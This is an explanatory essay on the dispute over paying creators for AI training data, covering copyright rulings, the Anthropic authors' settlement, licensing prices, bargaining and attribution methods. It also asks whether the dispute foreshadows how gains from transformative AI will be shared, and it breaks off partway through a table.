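# Does the dispute over paying for AI training data foreshadow who will gain from transformative AI?

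## What is the dispute over training data, and what might it foreshadow?

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, are trained on very large collections of text, images, sound and code, known as training data. People made most of this material for other purposes, and the companies that build the models mostly copied it without asking or paying. Authors, musicians, illustrators, photographers and newspapers have objected in parliaments and in court. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), an article for a campaign group of copyright owners, puts the number of lawsuits at over 100.

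The dispute is over input appropriation, which means using other people's works as training data without permission or payment. The term describes what AI companies did and leaves open whether they broke any law.

In the dispute over training data, people supplied something that AI companies needed, the companies built valuable products from it, and nobody had agreed beforehand how to divide the proceeds. If AI comes to do much of the work that people now do for pay, far more of them could end up in a similar position. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) already extends the worry from artists and news publishers to the millions of workers who may lose their jobs to AI trained on their works.

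### How a model learns from copied works

The models are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's output is nonsense at first. Training adjusts them by trial and error. A language model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) uses a line from *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. Given the words "There are few", the network assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Austen wrote "people", so the training program adjusts the weights to make "people" slightly more likely, then moves on to the next word. After training on enough passages, the network can continue sentences that nobody has written before. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures paired with captions.

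Models generally predict better when trained on more text, which is why developers want so much of it. Google researchers reported in 2022 that they had trained a model on more than 2 billion documents, including 4 million books. It is less clear how much data developers need. A Cornell team trained an image generator on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3% as many as were used to train Stable Diffusion 2, and claimed comparable results.

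Training raises a copyright question because the owner of a work has the exclusive right to reproduce it, and training involves repeated copying. Developers download the works, convert them to other formats, filter them into new sets, copy those sets to faster storage and load them in batches into processors. Defenders of the practice compare it with a writer reading other writers for ideas, but a reader in a library makes no copy. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025) also points out that human readers have traditionally paid, in one form or another, for what they read.

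It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes and its training pictures some 80,000, so the weights cannot hold them all. Yet an image model given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a portrait nearly identical to one in its training data. The Office concluded that the answer varies from model to model, depending on how much protected expression each has memorised. The answer matters because anyone who copies a model that contains protected works might also infringe copyright.

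### Two legal answers to the same copying

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges apply it case by case, after the copying has happened, and the copier has to prove the defence. They weigh four statutory factors, with no set formula: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The Copyright Office expects different results for different products. It considers a model for research or analysis unlikely to replace the works it was trained on, but says that a company making commercial use of vast quantities of works to produce competing ones, especially if it obtained them illegally, goes beyond what courts have so far accepted as fair. In September 2026, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against a firm whose legal search tool competed with the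 owner of the copied material. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, interprets the ruling as depending on the tool's purpose. The tool did not generate text, and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the general question as unsettled in November.

A text-and-data-mining exception is a rule, set in advance, that allows copying for computer analysis, sometimes unless the owner objects. The European Union adopted its version in 2019. Research organisations and cultural institutions with lawful access to a work may mine it for scientific research. Anyone else with lawful access may mine it for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Japan's exception depends instead on the copier's purpose. It covers AI development if the copier does not aim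 to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments in the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

Legislators wrote the European rule with older techniques in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether it fits generative AI. In a case about Google's chatbot, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that training reproduces works but neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudices rightsholders (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The judges need not follow him, and they may never reach the question. He also advised them to declare the questions on training inadmissible, partly because no evidence showed that Google had trained on the articles in the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*).

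Under American fair use, a developer copies first and risks losing in court later. The European exception puts the burden on rightsholders, whose work may be copied unless they object. Critics told the Copyright Office that objecting achieves little, because an objection affects only future training sets and many works are on websites that their owners do not control. Neither rule sets a price, so a rightsholder gets paid only if an AI company fears losing a lawsuit or wants something the rightsholder has managed to keep from it.

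### Creators, rightsholders and rent

A creator is a person who makes a work, such as an author, musician, illustrator or journalist. A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher or a record label. A self-published novelist is both, while a staff reporter is usually only the creator, because the newspaper owns the articles.

Economists often group creators with the companies that sell their work. Lutes counts both the recording artist and the record label as rightsholders, but adds that they may react quite differently to AI. The artist may care most about controlling the song and what others do with it, while the label may be pleased with a technology that makes music cheaper to produce. So even if a law obliges AI companies to pay copyright owners, creators' contracts determine how much of the money reaches them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of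 AI Training Data*, found that 17 of 24 major data deals paid only intermediaries, and not the journalists, researchers or forum users who had produced the material.

The parties are fighting mostly over rent, which economists define as income above what is needed to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. Suppose an AI company takes in $100 million a year from a writing assistant. Chips, electricity and staff cost $60 million, and the investors could earn $10 million by putting their money elsewhere. The company needs $70 million to stay in this business, and the remaining $30 million is rent.

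Now suppose the assistant also costs authors $10 million a year in lost sales. If the company cannot do without their books and needs their consent, any payment between $10 million and $30 million leaves both sides better off than no deal. The amount depends on who can hold out longer. If a court declares the copying lawful, the company can pay nothing, and the authors bear the loss. Rivals may also train on the same books and undercut the price until revenue falls to $70 million, in which case the rent goes to customers instead of the authors or shareholders.

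Copyright can also produce rent. It lets owners charge more than the cost of an extra copy so that they can recover the expense of making the work. Lutes argues that paying creators more than is needed to get the socially best amount of creative work is inefficient. This is a serious argument against very large payments, but it does not show that the AI company should keep the money. In the example, the company would keep operating if it lost any part of the $30 million.

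### Who would pay, and on what ground

The dispute has produced or revived four kinds of proposal, and each rests on a different reason for paying someone.

With a collective licence, AI companies pay a collecting society, which licenses many owners' works together and passes on the money. Rightsholders receive the money because they own what the company used, so a singer who has signed away her rights gets only what her contract allows. Pasquale and colleagues would strengthen such property claims with a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license works for AI training.

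A levy is a compulsory charge on a product or on revenue, paid into a fund for creators or the public. Supporters can justify a levy on AI companies by the harm AI causes. A translator can lose commissions to a machine even if her translations were not in the training data, so a harm-based fund could pay people whom no licence would cover.

A data dividend is a regular payment to people in return for the use of their data. People would qualify by having contributed data, so it could go to many who have never thought of themselves as creators but have written product reviews or answered questions on forums. AI companies might pay it directly, or the state might collect the money from them and distribute it.

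The remaining proposal is public ownership or taxation. One example is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns go to citizens or public services. Shareholders or taxpayers bear the cost, depending on how the state acquires the assets. People qualify as citizens, even if they have never written anything. A windfall clause is a company's binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. It could benefit a similarly broad group, but the company pays because it promised to, and it sets the terms.

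These grounds may not remain equally strong. If developers stop needing new human works, claims based on property and contribution weaken, at least for the future. Claims based on harm grow as AI takes over more jobs, and claims based on citizenship do not depend on either change.

### Three readings of "foreshadow"

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system could outdo every living mathematician and still not meet this definition if firms hardly used it. Transformative AI could greatly reduce the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to people for work rather than to owners of capital. This matters because most people live on what they earn from work.

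The dispute over training data might foreshadow who gains from transformative AI in one of two ways, or not at all. It might be only an early sign, as a falling barometer signals a storm without causing it. Or it might also help shape the outcome, as a first court ruling does when later judges follow it.

On the same-forces reading, the dispute indicates how larger AI gains will be divided, because the bargaining power that decides creators' pay will also decide those shares. If so, owners of big paywalled catalogues should get deals because they can withhold their works, and bloggers should not, however well they write. Creators' pay should fall as developers learn to manage without their works. New legal rights should change little unless the people who hold them can afford to refuse a deal. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, raises roughly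 this doubt about Szpunar's opinion, arguing that it takes for granted that publishers can bargain when no competition authority has found that they can. Outside the arts, shares should go to groups that control something AI companies cannot do without, such as electricity or hospital records. A weak group with a large and lasting share would count against this reading.

On the precedent reading, the laws, institutions and arguments developed for creators will later be reused for everyone. Such institutions do last. The Copyright Office warns that a statutory licence, a law that permits a use without consent in return for a set payment, can set practices "in stone", and notes that by the 1960s American record producers thought theirs too important to give up. But the precedent reading also requires these schemes to spread. If it is right, lawmakers will borrow from them, for example by widening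 a levy for illustrators to cover displaced office workers, or by letting a collecting society represent call-centre staff whose recorded calls trained a system. Countries that acted early for creators will also act early for others, even where workers have no unusual strength. Precedents can also hurt later claimants. If courts settle that companies may train AI on books without paying, companies will use the same argument against anyone who asks for a dividend.

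Another reading is that creators are a special case, too unusual to predict anything wider. They already had a property right in copyright, and labels, publishers and collecting societies to enforce it, whereas an accountant has no copyright in the way she closes the books. Creators are also unusually weak in one respect, since AI companies already hold copies of their past work and refusing now withholds only future work. If this reading is correct, the effects of what creators win or lose should be confined to copyright law. How creators fare in different countries should not predict what other workers later receive, and we would expect campaigners for wider sharing to argue from taxes, wages and votes and rarely mention authors.

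Small payments to creators would fit all of these readings, so the size of the payments is a poor test. It would be more informative if a parliament granted novelists a generous levy out of sympathy, although they had almost no market power. If the same forces govern both payments for training data and the wider gains from AI, AI companies would soon reduce the levy or find a way around it. If precedent is what counts, the levy would survive and other groups would obtain levies modelled on it. If creators are a special case, the levy may well survive, but only the novelists would benefit.

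## Who has been paid for training data so far, and how much?

The largest payment any AI company has agreed to make to authors and publishers is $1.5 billion, which Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, agreed to in 2025 to settle the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The settlement covered a piracy claim, since a judge had already decided that the training itself was lawful. The rest of the money has been paid as licence fees, mostly to companies with large catalogues, and as wages to people hired to write new material for the models.

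### Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic's staff downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, mainly from the collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 the company hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books with less legal trouble. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, and bought millions of printed books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024.

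The case went to William Alsup, a federal judge in northern California, who ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (June 2025) that training on the authors' books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic had used the books for a very different purpose from the one they were written for. He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because each scan only replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He did not have to decide whether Claude could lawfully reproduce the books for its users, because the authors had not alleged that it did so.

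On this reasoning, a developer can buy a used paperback, scan it and train on it without asking anyone, and the author earns nothing. The piracy claim was worth far more. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the registered books that Anthropic had taken from the two collections. American courts can award fixed sums for each infringed work, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 books eventually listed, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. The trial was due to start in December, and the two sides signed a term sheet in August.

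So the $1.5 billion settlement, the largest payment in the dispute over training data, was not strictly speaking a payment for training data. The amount mostly reflects how risky a trial looked to Anthropic, and is little evidence of what the books were worth for training Claude. Anthropic also stated in the settlement that it had not used the two collections to train any model it released commercially.

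Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Dividing the fund by the listed works gives $3,109 each. The lawyers asked for $300 million and got $101.6 million, just under 7% of the fund, and running the settlement will cost up to about $21 million more. But owners claimed only 440,490 of the works, and the money for the rest goes to those who did claim, which roughly cancels out these costs. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. That implies a total of about $3,150 for each claimed work.

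Payments from the Anthropic settlement began in the week of 23 November 2026. *Bloomsbury receives £7.2m first payout from Anthropic settlement* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the British publisher has used its share to help clear the debt from an acquisition. Anthropic owes the last part of the settlement within 30 days of its stock-market flotation, which took place in mid-November. According to the official claims website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, works are left out of the first round if their claimants disagree about how to divide the money, and a court-appointed referee settles any dispute that the claimants cannot resolve themselves.

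### How authors and publishers divide the $3,150

For novels, general non-fiction and university-press books, the author and publisher split the payment evenly by default. The author gets about $1,575, about $1,100 of it in the first instalment. An author who owns all the rights, because she self-published or the publisher returned them, keeps the full amount.

Textbook authors have no default split. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) describes a complaint from the Textbook and Academic Authors Association that publishers in many cases claim 85% to 95% of the award. If the publisher takes 90% of a $3,150 award, the author gets $315, and a lawyer would probably cost more than the author could win. Publishers wrote the contracts, which are often more than 20 pages long, before anyone was thinking about AI training. The association estimates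 that educational authors make up a quarter of the class. If a quarter of the money is for textbooks, publishers keep 90% of that, and authors and publishers split the rest evenly, then authors get about 40 cents of each dollar overall. Authors who own their books outright raise this figure, but nobody has published how many there are.

Publishers have an advantage because they have many titles in the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, counts 14,087 Bloomsbury titles, worth about $21 million to the company. A publisher with that much at stake can pay lawyers to work out one position and apply it to every title, while each author argues over one book. This fits the same-forces reading quite well, since what authors receive for the same work depends a good deal on how easily they can contest a publisher's claim.

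Many other authors got nothing. A book qualified only if someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, and the list of qualifying works has about one work for every fifteen copies that Anthropic downloaded. Some of those copies were surely duplicates, but some authors lost their claim because their publisher failed to register their books in time. Macmillan, one of the largest American publishers, has offered to compensate its authors for this.

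*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors who did qualify regard the sum as small next to the continuing threat from generative AI. The settlement compensates them for Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025 and gives them no continuing income. They can still sue over later copying or over what Claude produces. Some objectors wanted a continuing licence scheme, or credit in Claude's answers, but Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond what the settlement could provide.

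### Rulings that move the price

No court has yet given creators in general a right to payment for training, but the rulings change what each side could lose by refusing a deal.

Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled against thirteen authors who had sued Meta over its Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks these cases, he found Meta's use highly transformative and said that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had brought no evidence of it. Chhabria also thought that authors with better evidence might often win by showing that large numbers of AI-written books were crowding out their own, a theory lawyers call market dilution. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Neither decision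 binds other judges, so later plaintiffs have been building the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing.

The appeal that Thomson Reuters won in September 2026 over the legal search tool carries more legal authority but covers narrower ground. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in court opinions. A start-up named Ross built the tool and advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, drawing questions from thousands of headnotes, and the trial judge found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied. The appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Unlike a chatbot,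 the tool only returned passages from existing opinions.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, the owners' campaign group, argues that the ruling's reasoning carries over to chatbots. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court protected summaries that leave little room for original expression, and did a disservice to fair use. The decision probably helps owners most when the AI replaces their own product, as with a legal publisher or a newspaper whose readers stop visiting its site. A novelist would have more trouble showing that a chatbot substitutes for her novel. The appeal judges decided only whether the headnotes were protected and whether copying them was fair, so no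 sum has come out of the case yet.

European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model can itself be an infringing copy of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music, against OpenAI. The judges found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that this amounted to copying, and that the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover it. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier the High Court in London had mostly rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, since its weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. If the Munich view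 prevails, a developer selling a model in Europe may need a licence wherever the training happened, but if the London view prevails, the developer can avoid the question by training abroad.

Far more is at stake in New York, where newspapers, authors and other publishers have sued OpenAI. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. OpenAI has asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to rule for it without a trial, and quotes briefs supporting fair use, including one from the US government. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026) told the judge that "robust" markets for training licences already exist, so unpaid copying does measurable harm. Both judges who ruled in June 2025 had refused to count lost training fees as harm, partly because the argument is circular, since a fee is lost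 only if the owner had a right to it. Signing a licence lets an AI company avoid a dispute with one owner, but it also gives other owners evidence that a licensing market exists.

### Who gets licensing deals, and at what price

Most buyers and sellers keep their prices secret. The published figures are from 2023 to 2025, and most concern companies that own a large archive and can control access to it. Newspapers reported the News Corp and New York Times prices, and the sellers disclosed the others.

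| Seller | Buyer | Known price | Approximate sum for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, newspapers | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | $50 million |
| Reddit, discussion forums | Google and others | $203 million over two to three years | $66 million (2024) |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | $25 million |
| Shutterstock, stock pictures | OpenAI and others | Total for the year | $104 million (2023) |
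| Informa, academic books and journals | Microsoft and others | Total for the year | $75 million (2024) |
| Wiley, academic books and journals | Several AI developers | Total for the year | $40 million (fiscal 2025) |

These add up to about $360 million a year. The sum overstates what developers pay for training alone, because several deals also let a chatbot display or summarise current articles, and some of the payments may not recur. But it leaves out every deal with an undisclosed price, including Universal Music's settlement with the song generator Udio and Warner Music's with its rival Suno, both from late 2025.

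Individual creators seldom sign such contracts themselves. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most of the major deals they examined paid only the intermediary. Google licensed posts written by Reddit's users, for example, but the contracts gave those users no payment. The French newspaper *Le Monde*, by contrast, agreed to pass on a quarter of its income from such deals to its journalists.

The publisher HarperCollins made one of the best-known offers for single works. In 2024 it asked some of its non-fiction authors to let a technology company, which press reports identified as Microsoft, train on their books for three years at a price of $5,000 a title. Authors could refuse, and those who agreed got $2,500 a title, about $900 more than the default share of the Anthropic settlement. HarperCollins picked particular older titles, and publishers have not made such offers for every book, so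 an average book would not fetch $5,000.

Shutterstock's Contributor Fund is at the other end of the range. The company set it up in 2022, after supplying OpenAI with pictures. Shutterstock pays a share of its data-licensing income into the fund and divides it among the photographers and illustrators whose work was in the sets it sold. Contributors who compared their statements in 2023 reported less than one cent per picture. Someone with 2,000 pictures in the sets would have received under $20, though the fund pays again as Shutterstock makes further sales. Contributors are paid automatically, without having to sue. The payments are so small partly because a buyer who needs millions of pictures has little need for any particular one.

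### People paid to write new training data

AI companies also pay people to create new training data. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists write hard questions with model answers, grade AI output, and write the grading criteria. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, its payments would equal the Anthropic settlement in about 1,000 days. Surge AI, a competitor, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters.

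An author's default share of the settlement equals the pay for less than 19 hours of this work, even though a book can take years and usually shows more skill than a set of graded answers. But the book already exists and can be copied, whereas a cardiologist's answer to a new question does not exist until she writes it. She can set a price before she hands anything over, while an author whose book has been copied can only ask for payment afterwards. Alsup made a related point in his ruling, writing that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books but would have had to spend more on things like staff writers to produce good examples.

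Producing training data to order does not guarantee good pay. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home less than $2 an hour. They too were producing something new, but the contractor could easily replace them. Experts with rare knowledge do well, but only while AI companies still need them. They also typically sign over the rights to their work, so they get no share of what the product later earns, and their work may help a model do part of their job.

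### What share of AI revenue is this?

When Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement in the third quarter of 2025, the sum was more than its revenue for that quarter. A year later its quarterly revenue was twelve times as large, at $17 billion according to a November 2026 Fortune report, and the settlement equaled 8.8% of that, or about eight days' sales. The authors' payment was a lump sum, so it did not grow with revenue. A royalty of even 1% of revenue would have brought in $170 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and would have overtaken the settlement in a little over two years even if revenue had stopped growing.

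The calculation for the industry is much rougher. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web (November 2026). Together with Anthropic's $17 billion, that makes $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at the same pace.

| Payments counted | Sum | Share of $108 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the licences with known prices | $0.36 billion | 0.3% |
| The same, if secret deals make the true total three times as large | $1.1 billion | 1% |
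| The licences with known prices plus the whole Anthropic settlement | $1.9 billion | 1.7% |
| Licences at three times the known total plus the whole Anthropic settlement | $2.6 billion | 2.4% |

AI companies probably pay about 1% of their revenue or less for existing works in an ordinary year, and perhaps 2% in a year that includes a settlement as large as Anthropic's. The factor of three is a guess. The licence figures are also older than the revenue figures, and payments may have grown since. Including income from the AI services that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon sell would lower the percentages. The table also leaves out wages for commissioned data. Payments to Mercor's contractors and from Surge's customers alone would add about $1.5 billion, or 1.4% of revenue, so developers may well spend more each year on new material than on all the existing works they license.

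None of this shows how much rent there is to divide. Both companies made operating losses in that quarter, and 1% of revenue means something different for a firm that loses money than for one with large profits.

The New York case could make the estimate obsolete. If OpenAI had to pay Anthropic's rate of $3,109 per work for all 10.8 million works, it would owe about $34 billion, nearly a third of the two companies' combined annual revenue. At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work, it would still owe $8.1 billion. But many of the works may not qualify, and a judge or jury may find that the training was fair use, in which case OpenAI would owe nothing for the training.

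## Why is each work worth so little to an AI company when all of them together are worth so much?

Shutterstock's contributors reported earning less than a cent per picture, although nobody could build an image generator without pictures. The price a company will pay for a picture depends on how much it would lose by doing without that one picture, which is almost nothing.

Economists distinguish a good's marginal value, which is what one more unit adds, from the total value of all its units. Nobody can live without water, for example, yet a litre from the tap costs a fraction of a cent because few households would miss one litre. Something similar happens with training data because works overlap. A model that has learned from a hundred thousand recipes gains little from another. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites evidence from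 many settings that extra data improves performance at a diminishing rate.

Training data is also non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) contrasts it with a chair, which only one person can sit on at a time. Any number of companies can train on the same novel while its author goes on selling it. The price therefore has no floor. A carpenter will not sell chairs for less than they cost to make, but a novelist has already written her book, and letting one more company copy it costs her nothing unless the model takes away her readers. If it doesn't, she is better off accepting a tiny payment than none.

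### What one owner can get, and what all of them can

Suppose a million owners each have one work. A model is worth $100 million if it is trained on all of these works and $20 million if it is trained on none of them. How much should the company pay?

Economists often work out how two sides would divide the gains from a deal with a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the extra value the deal creates. The shares are equal if the two sides have equal bargaining power. If a deal would cost the owners nothing, their payment is *b* × (*V* − *V*₀), where *V* is the model's value with their works, *V*₀ is its value without them, and *b* is the owners' share of the bargaining power.

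If all the owners bargain together, they can withhold $80 million of value. If they have equal bargaining power with the company, they get half of that, which is $40 million in total and $40 each. The company keeps $60 million.

Now suppose one owner bargains alone, while the other 999,999 let the company use their works. The loss she can threaten to cause depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the model is worth $20 million with a single work, and each tenfold increase in the number of works adds $13.3 million, so it is worth $100 million with a million works. Withdrawing one work out of the million then costs the company $5.79, and she gets half of that, $2.90. If every owner bargains this way, the company pays $2.9 million in total instead of $40 million for the same works.

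| Owners who bargain together | Company's loss if they withdraw | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.79 | $2.90 |
| 100,000 | $610,000 | $3.05 |
| 500,000 | $4.0 million | $4.01 |
| 900,000 | $13.3 million | $7.41 |
| 990,000 | $26.7 million | $13.47 |
| All 1,000,000 | $80 million | $40.00 |

The gap comes entirely from the overlap between works. If each work added the same $80, a lone owner would also get $40 and would have no reason to join the others. With overlap, even if half the owners act together, each gets only about a dollar more than they would alone, because the company can train on the other half's works. So a collecting society needs to represent nearly all the owners before its size alone gives it much bargaining power.

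The example treats all works as interchangeable, but real works are not. Tomorrow's news has few substitutes, as does the only large archive in a small language. The lack of substitutes probably explains the big newspaper deals better than size does, since with the example's numbers the owner of a tenth of all the works would get only 15 cents more per work than the owner of a single work.

Other assumptions would give the owners a different amount. If the company is the more patient side and takes three quarters of the gain, the owners get $20 million instead of $40 million. If the model would cost the owners $10 million in lost sales, a deal creates only $70 million of extra value, and they get $45 million, which is their $10 million back plus half of the $70 million. If several developers want the works, owners may sell to each of them, though competition may reduce what each developer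 can earn from its model.

The most doubtful assumption is that owners can withdraw their works. They cannot remove them from a model that has already been trained on them, and on Alsup's reasoning an American developer that has bought a copy may train its next model on it too. Suppose $70 million of the $80 million comes from works the company already holds and may lawfully use. The owners can then withhold only new works, worth $10 million, and even if they all bargain together they get $5 million. The existing works are still worth a lot in total, but their owners cannot get more money by threatening to withhold them.

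### Can anyone measure what each work contributed?

Joint bargaining determines how much the company pays, but the owners still have to divide the money. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide the value of something people made together. It gives each person the average of what they add to the total, across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

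A model might be worth 20 without either of two similar cookbooks, 60 with one of them and 70 with both. Whichever book is added first adds 40, and the second adds 10. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each cook gets 25 and together they receive the full 50 that the books add. If the company instead paid each cook only what it would lose by dropping her book and keeping the other, it would pay 20 in total. The Shapley value is attractive because it does not penalise the cooks for writing similar books, but it is only a rule for dividing money, and someone still has to make the company pay.

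Calculating exact Shapley values is infeasible because it requires training and valuing a model for every possible combination of contributors. Even 20 contributors would need more than a million training runs. For image generators, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) replaces the retraining with an approximation that takes less compute, for cases where prompts name the artist or brand. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, considers the Shapley approach practical only for sharing revenue among a few large data providers. The calculation also requires a measure of a model's value, and there is no agreement on a fair measure or on how to turn it into money.

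Influence functions take less computation. They estimate how one of a finished model's outputs would have changed if the training program had given a particular text slightly less weight. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three versions on small language models. They trained each model once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that contained a chosen feature, such as a reflexive like "himself" or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For the test questions that the full model got right and the reduced one got wrong, they checked whether the influence scores identified the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature, and the results varied with the setting. Their largest model learned from 5.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process,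 which is tiny by commercial standards.

Better computing would not remove all of the difficulty. Influence functions try to estimate how a model would change if its developer left out one text and trained it again. That is the text's marginal value, which was close to nothing in the bargaining example. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this quantity is very sensitive to the randomness of training and can miss the combined effect of a group of texts. Even if it were measured perfectly, each of a million authors whose works overlap would get almost nothing.

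Payments would also give people a reason to manipulate the measurements. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports his claim. Developers could change the results too. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) cut the share of payments going to authors by up to 62.5% in a small test model, using a kind of further training that developers already do, though the model also became worse at predicting the authors' text.

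For music, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that are simpler than estimates of influence. Similarity searches can find training tracks that an output resembles or copies, although resemblance does not prove influence. If a system records which tracks it used to make a song, auditors can check the record. These methods suit a song built from a few known recordings much better than a chatbot's paragraph, which millions of texts may each have influenced slightly. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" and notes that commercial services do not even disclose their training data. It also suggests that blanket licences could meet some financial aims without tracing individual outputs. So for the next few years, a fund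 for authors would probably have to divide its money by cruder measures, such as the number and type of works. At best, it could use Shapley values to divide the money first among a few large groups.

### What a platform does when it has to pay

The discussion so far assumes that the model's value is fixed and covers only who gets it. But paying for data may also lead a company to change its prices, which would affect who keeps their customers. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) analyse a platform similar to Shutterstock that sells creators' pictures and lets customers generate pictures with an AI trained on them.

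There are two creators, a stronger one, H, and a weaker one, L. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between L's style and H's. To a customer, a creator's picture is worth its quality minus a penalty for how far its style is from the customer's taste. If the AI has learned from both creators, it matches every taste exactly. The platform first sets one price for all creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator then decides whether to stay, and finally the customers choose. Creators receive a share of the revenue from their own pictures and pay a fixed cost to stay. If a creator leaves, the AI loses her training data.

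Luo and colleagues illustrate the result with qualities of 0.7 for H and 0.4 for L, and a creators' share of 30%. In dollar terms, with 1,000 customers, H's picture is worth $70 to someone whose taste it fits perfectly, L's is worth $40 and the AI's is worth $55. Staying costs L $516.

If the platform does not pay for data, creators must let it train on their pictures in order to sell there, and it keeps all the revenue from AI pictures. It earns more from an AI picture than from a creator's, so it has a reason to steer customers towards the AI. But L earns money only from her sales, and if they fall too far she leaves and the AI gets worse. The platform therefore charges $35 for creators' pictures and $55 for AI pictures. At those prices L sells 49 pictures, and her 30% share just covers the $516 she needs to stay.

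If the platform has to pay, creators may refuse training, and those who agree split 30% of the AI revenue equally. L's half comes to about $7,600, so she will stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales, and it raises the price of creators' pictures to $62.50. Nobody values L's pictures at more than $40, so she loses all her customers. The AI is the same whether or not the platform has to pay, and its price stays at $55.

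| | Before AI | AI, creators not paid for data | AI, creators paid for data |
|---|---|---|---|
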